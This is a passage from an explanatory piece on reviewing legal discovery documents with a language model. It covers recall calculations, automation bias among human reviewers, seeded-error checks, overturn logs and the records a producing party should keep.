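Reviewers who read every document can correct any of the model's errors, but they also add their own. With these figures, recall falls from the model's 85% to 80% if the reviewers' decisions are final. The company could instead produce every document that either the model or a reviewer labelled responsive. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 3% of the responsive documents (15% × 20%), and recall would be 97%. In practice, the model and the reviewers would probably miss some of the same difficult documents.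 The company would also produce the non-responsive documents that either one had wrongly selected.

Reviewers who read only flagged documents can remove the 4,250 that the model flagged by mistake, but they cannot recover the 750 responsive documents it missed. Recall after this step is the model's recall (85%) multiplied by the share of responsive documents that the reviewers recognise (80%), which gives 68%. Even reviewers who made no mistakes could not raise it above 85%.

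The same limit matters more for privilege. If people read only the documents that a model predicts are privileged, they can release any that the company has no right to withhold. But they won't see the privileged documents that the model labelled "not privileged", so these checks alone cannot prevent a leak.

When people review only samples, the model's decisions stand for almost every document. The 2,000 discarded documents in the sample would include about 16 responsive ones, and adding these to the production would raise recall by only 0.3 percentage points. They are mainly useful for revealing larger problems through patterns among them, since each represents about 46 discarded documents. If half of all the missed documents used a phrase that the instructions had not explained, a corrected run might recover up to 375 documents and raise recall to 92.5%. A team that records the error rate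 but does not rerun the model would not get this improvement.

Checking only samples also leaves the wrongly flagged documents in the production, and they make up half of it. A company that finds this unacceptable can have people read the flagged documents and a random sample of the rest. It should then measure recall after the human decisions, to catch losses like those in the opioid test.

### Automation bias

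These calculations assume that seeing the model's label doesn't affect how well people judge a document. Automation bias can make that assumption wrong. If a model's labels are 98% correct, a person who reads 50 documents an hour will see about one wrong label an hour. After many correct labels in a row, reviewers can easily start confirming them without reading closely. A fluent rationale with a real quotation may draw their attention to the evidence for the label and away from the rest of the document. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such rationales may increase overreliance.

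No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often lawyers accept a model's wrong labels in document review. The closest evidence is the expert's second look in the opioid test, which could not show whether the changed labels were right.

A law firm could run a better experiment on its own reviewers. It would randomly assign them to see the document alone, the document with the model's label, or the document with both the label and the rationale. A separate panel would decide the correct labels in advance, and some of the model's labels would be wrong. If reviewers normally catch 90% of wrong labels, about 100 wrong labels in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 75%. The firm would need more wrong labels if a few reviewers made all the decisions, because one careless person could then account for the difference.

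Even a moderate bias could distort a recall estimate. Suppose a review found 4,200 responsive documents and discarded 90,000 others, of which 1,800 were responsive. True recall is 70%. A sample of 1,000 discarded documents contains 20 responsive ones. A lawyer who labels the sample without seeing the model's labels might recognise 18 of them, which gives an estimated recall of 72%. If the lawyer can see that the model labelled every document non-responsive and recognises only 12, the estimate rises to 80%, so the review appears to meet a common target even though its true recall is still 70%.

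### Remedies for automation bias

Blind first coding removes the cue, so it is the best protection for the final sample. It is harder to apply when people read only flagged documents, because they know why they were given each document. A team can weaken that cue by mixing discarded documents into the queue and telling reviewers about it. This adds reading time, and it does not help if the reviewers misunderstand the request in a way that matches the model's errors.

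Hiding the model's rationale until the reviewer has decided requires far fewer resources. The reviewer records a label, then reads the model's reasoning and may change the decision. The team keeps the reviewer's first and final labels to see what the reasoning changed. The software should also hide the model's label at first, since the label alone can influence the reviewer. This method is less convenient for long documents, because the reviewer can't use the model's quotation to go straight to the relevant page. For a hundred-page report, showing the quotation and hiding the argument may be reasonable, although the choice of quotation also influences the reviewer.

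Seeded errors measure whether reviewers are paying attention. The team takes documents that an expert has already labelled, gives some of them wrong labels and adds them to the queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If they also catch 200 genuine errors, about 50 probably remain, although the number could be from about 20 to 100.

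That estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. Obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look too good. The team must also restore the correct labels before production, especially if it has marked privileged documents as safe to release. No published trial appears to have tested seeding in a language-model review. Seeding is still worth using in a large review, because without it, reviewers' agreement with the model could mean either that the model is right or that they are deferring to it.

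An overturn log records every label that a person changes, who changed it, in which direction, and what they could see at the time. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend monitoring overturn rates to identify reviewers who need more training. Comparing reviewers' rates is fair only if they receive similar documents. If two people each check 500 documents drawn at random from the same queue, and one changes 40 labels while the other changes 5, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The log does not show which of them is right, so a senior lawyer has to label some of the same documents without seeing the earlier labels.

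The team can also use the log to detect a one-sided process. If reviewers reopen only the documents on which they disagree with the model, every change will bring their labels closer to the model's. The team should therefore also reopen a random sample of the documents on which reviewers and the model agreed, and a lawyer who has not seen the model's reasoning should decide contested documents.

### What the record must hold

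A signer may have to defend a review years later, after the vendor has replaced the model and the reviewers have moved to other jobs. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend recording the process as it happens. The table combines their list with items specific to language models.

| Part of the record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Product and model version, settings, the date of each run and any update during the review |
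| Instructions | Every version, the reason for each change and the name of the lawyer who approved the final one |
| Exclusions | The number and type of documents removed by search terms, file limits or errors, and how people reviewed them instead |
| Output | The score and label for every document from the run used for the production |
| Samples | The population, selection method, size, reviewers' qualifications, what they could see and every label |
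| Overturns | The original and final labels, who made each change and why |
| Reasons for stopping | The target, the results with their confidence intervals, any failed checks and corrections, and the expected cost and benefit of continuing |

The team should also keep results that missed the target. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that a production that failed its first check and passed after corrections may be easier to defend than one that nobody measured.

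The reasons for stopping should include numbers. Suppose the team estimates that 1% of the next 10,000 documents are responsive. At 50 documents an hour, people would spend 200 hours finding at most 100 responsive documents. That may justify stopping in a small contract dispute but not in a case about a fatal accident. If the team accepts a result below its original target, the record should show who made that decision and when. Ahmadia and colleagues sensibly advise against promising the other side a fixed figure before anyone knows the documents. But if the team lowers its target after a bad result without explaining why, meeting the new target is weak evidence of a reasonable inquiry.

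A party that keeps a record does not have to disclose all of it. Ahmadia and colleagues expect a party to be able to disclose its methods and overall results, while it may claim work-product protection for its instructions and its analysis of individual errors. Storing the two groups in separate files makes the methods and results easier to hand over. Under the 1983 committee note, lawyers do not have to reveal privileged communications or work product to show that a response was justified, and a judge can inspect such material privately.

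Suppose the competitor in the price-fixing case produces an email about "the usual arrangement" that the sales manager's company also held but did not produce, and the plaintiffs ask for sanctions. With a full record, the signer can find out whether a search term excluded the email, whether the software failed to read it, or which version of the instructions led the model to reject it. If the samples were sound and the email was one of the misses that the recall estimate predicted, the signer has a good argument that the inquiry was reasonable. But if the overturn log shows that a reviewer found three similar emails and nobody corrected the instructions, the record would help the plaintiffs.
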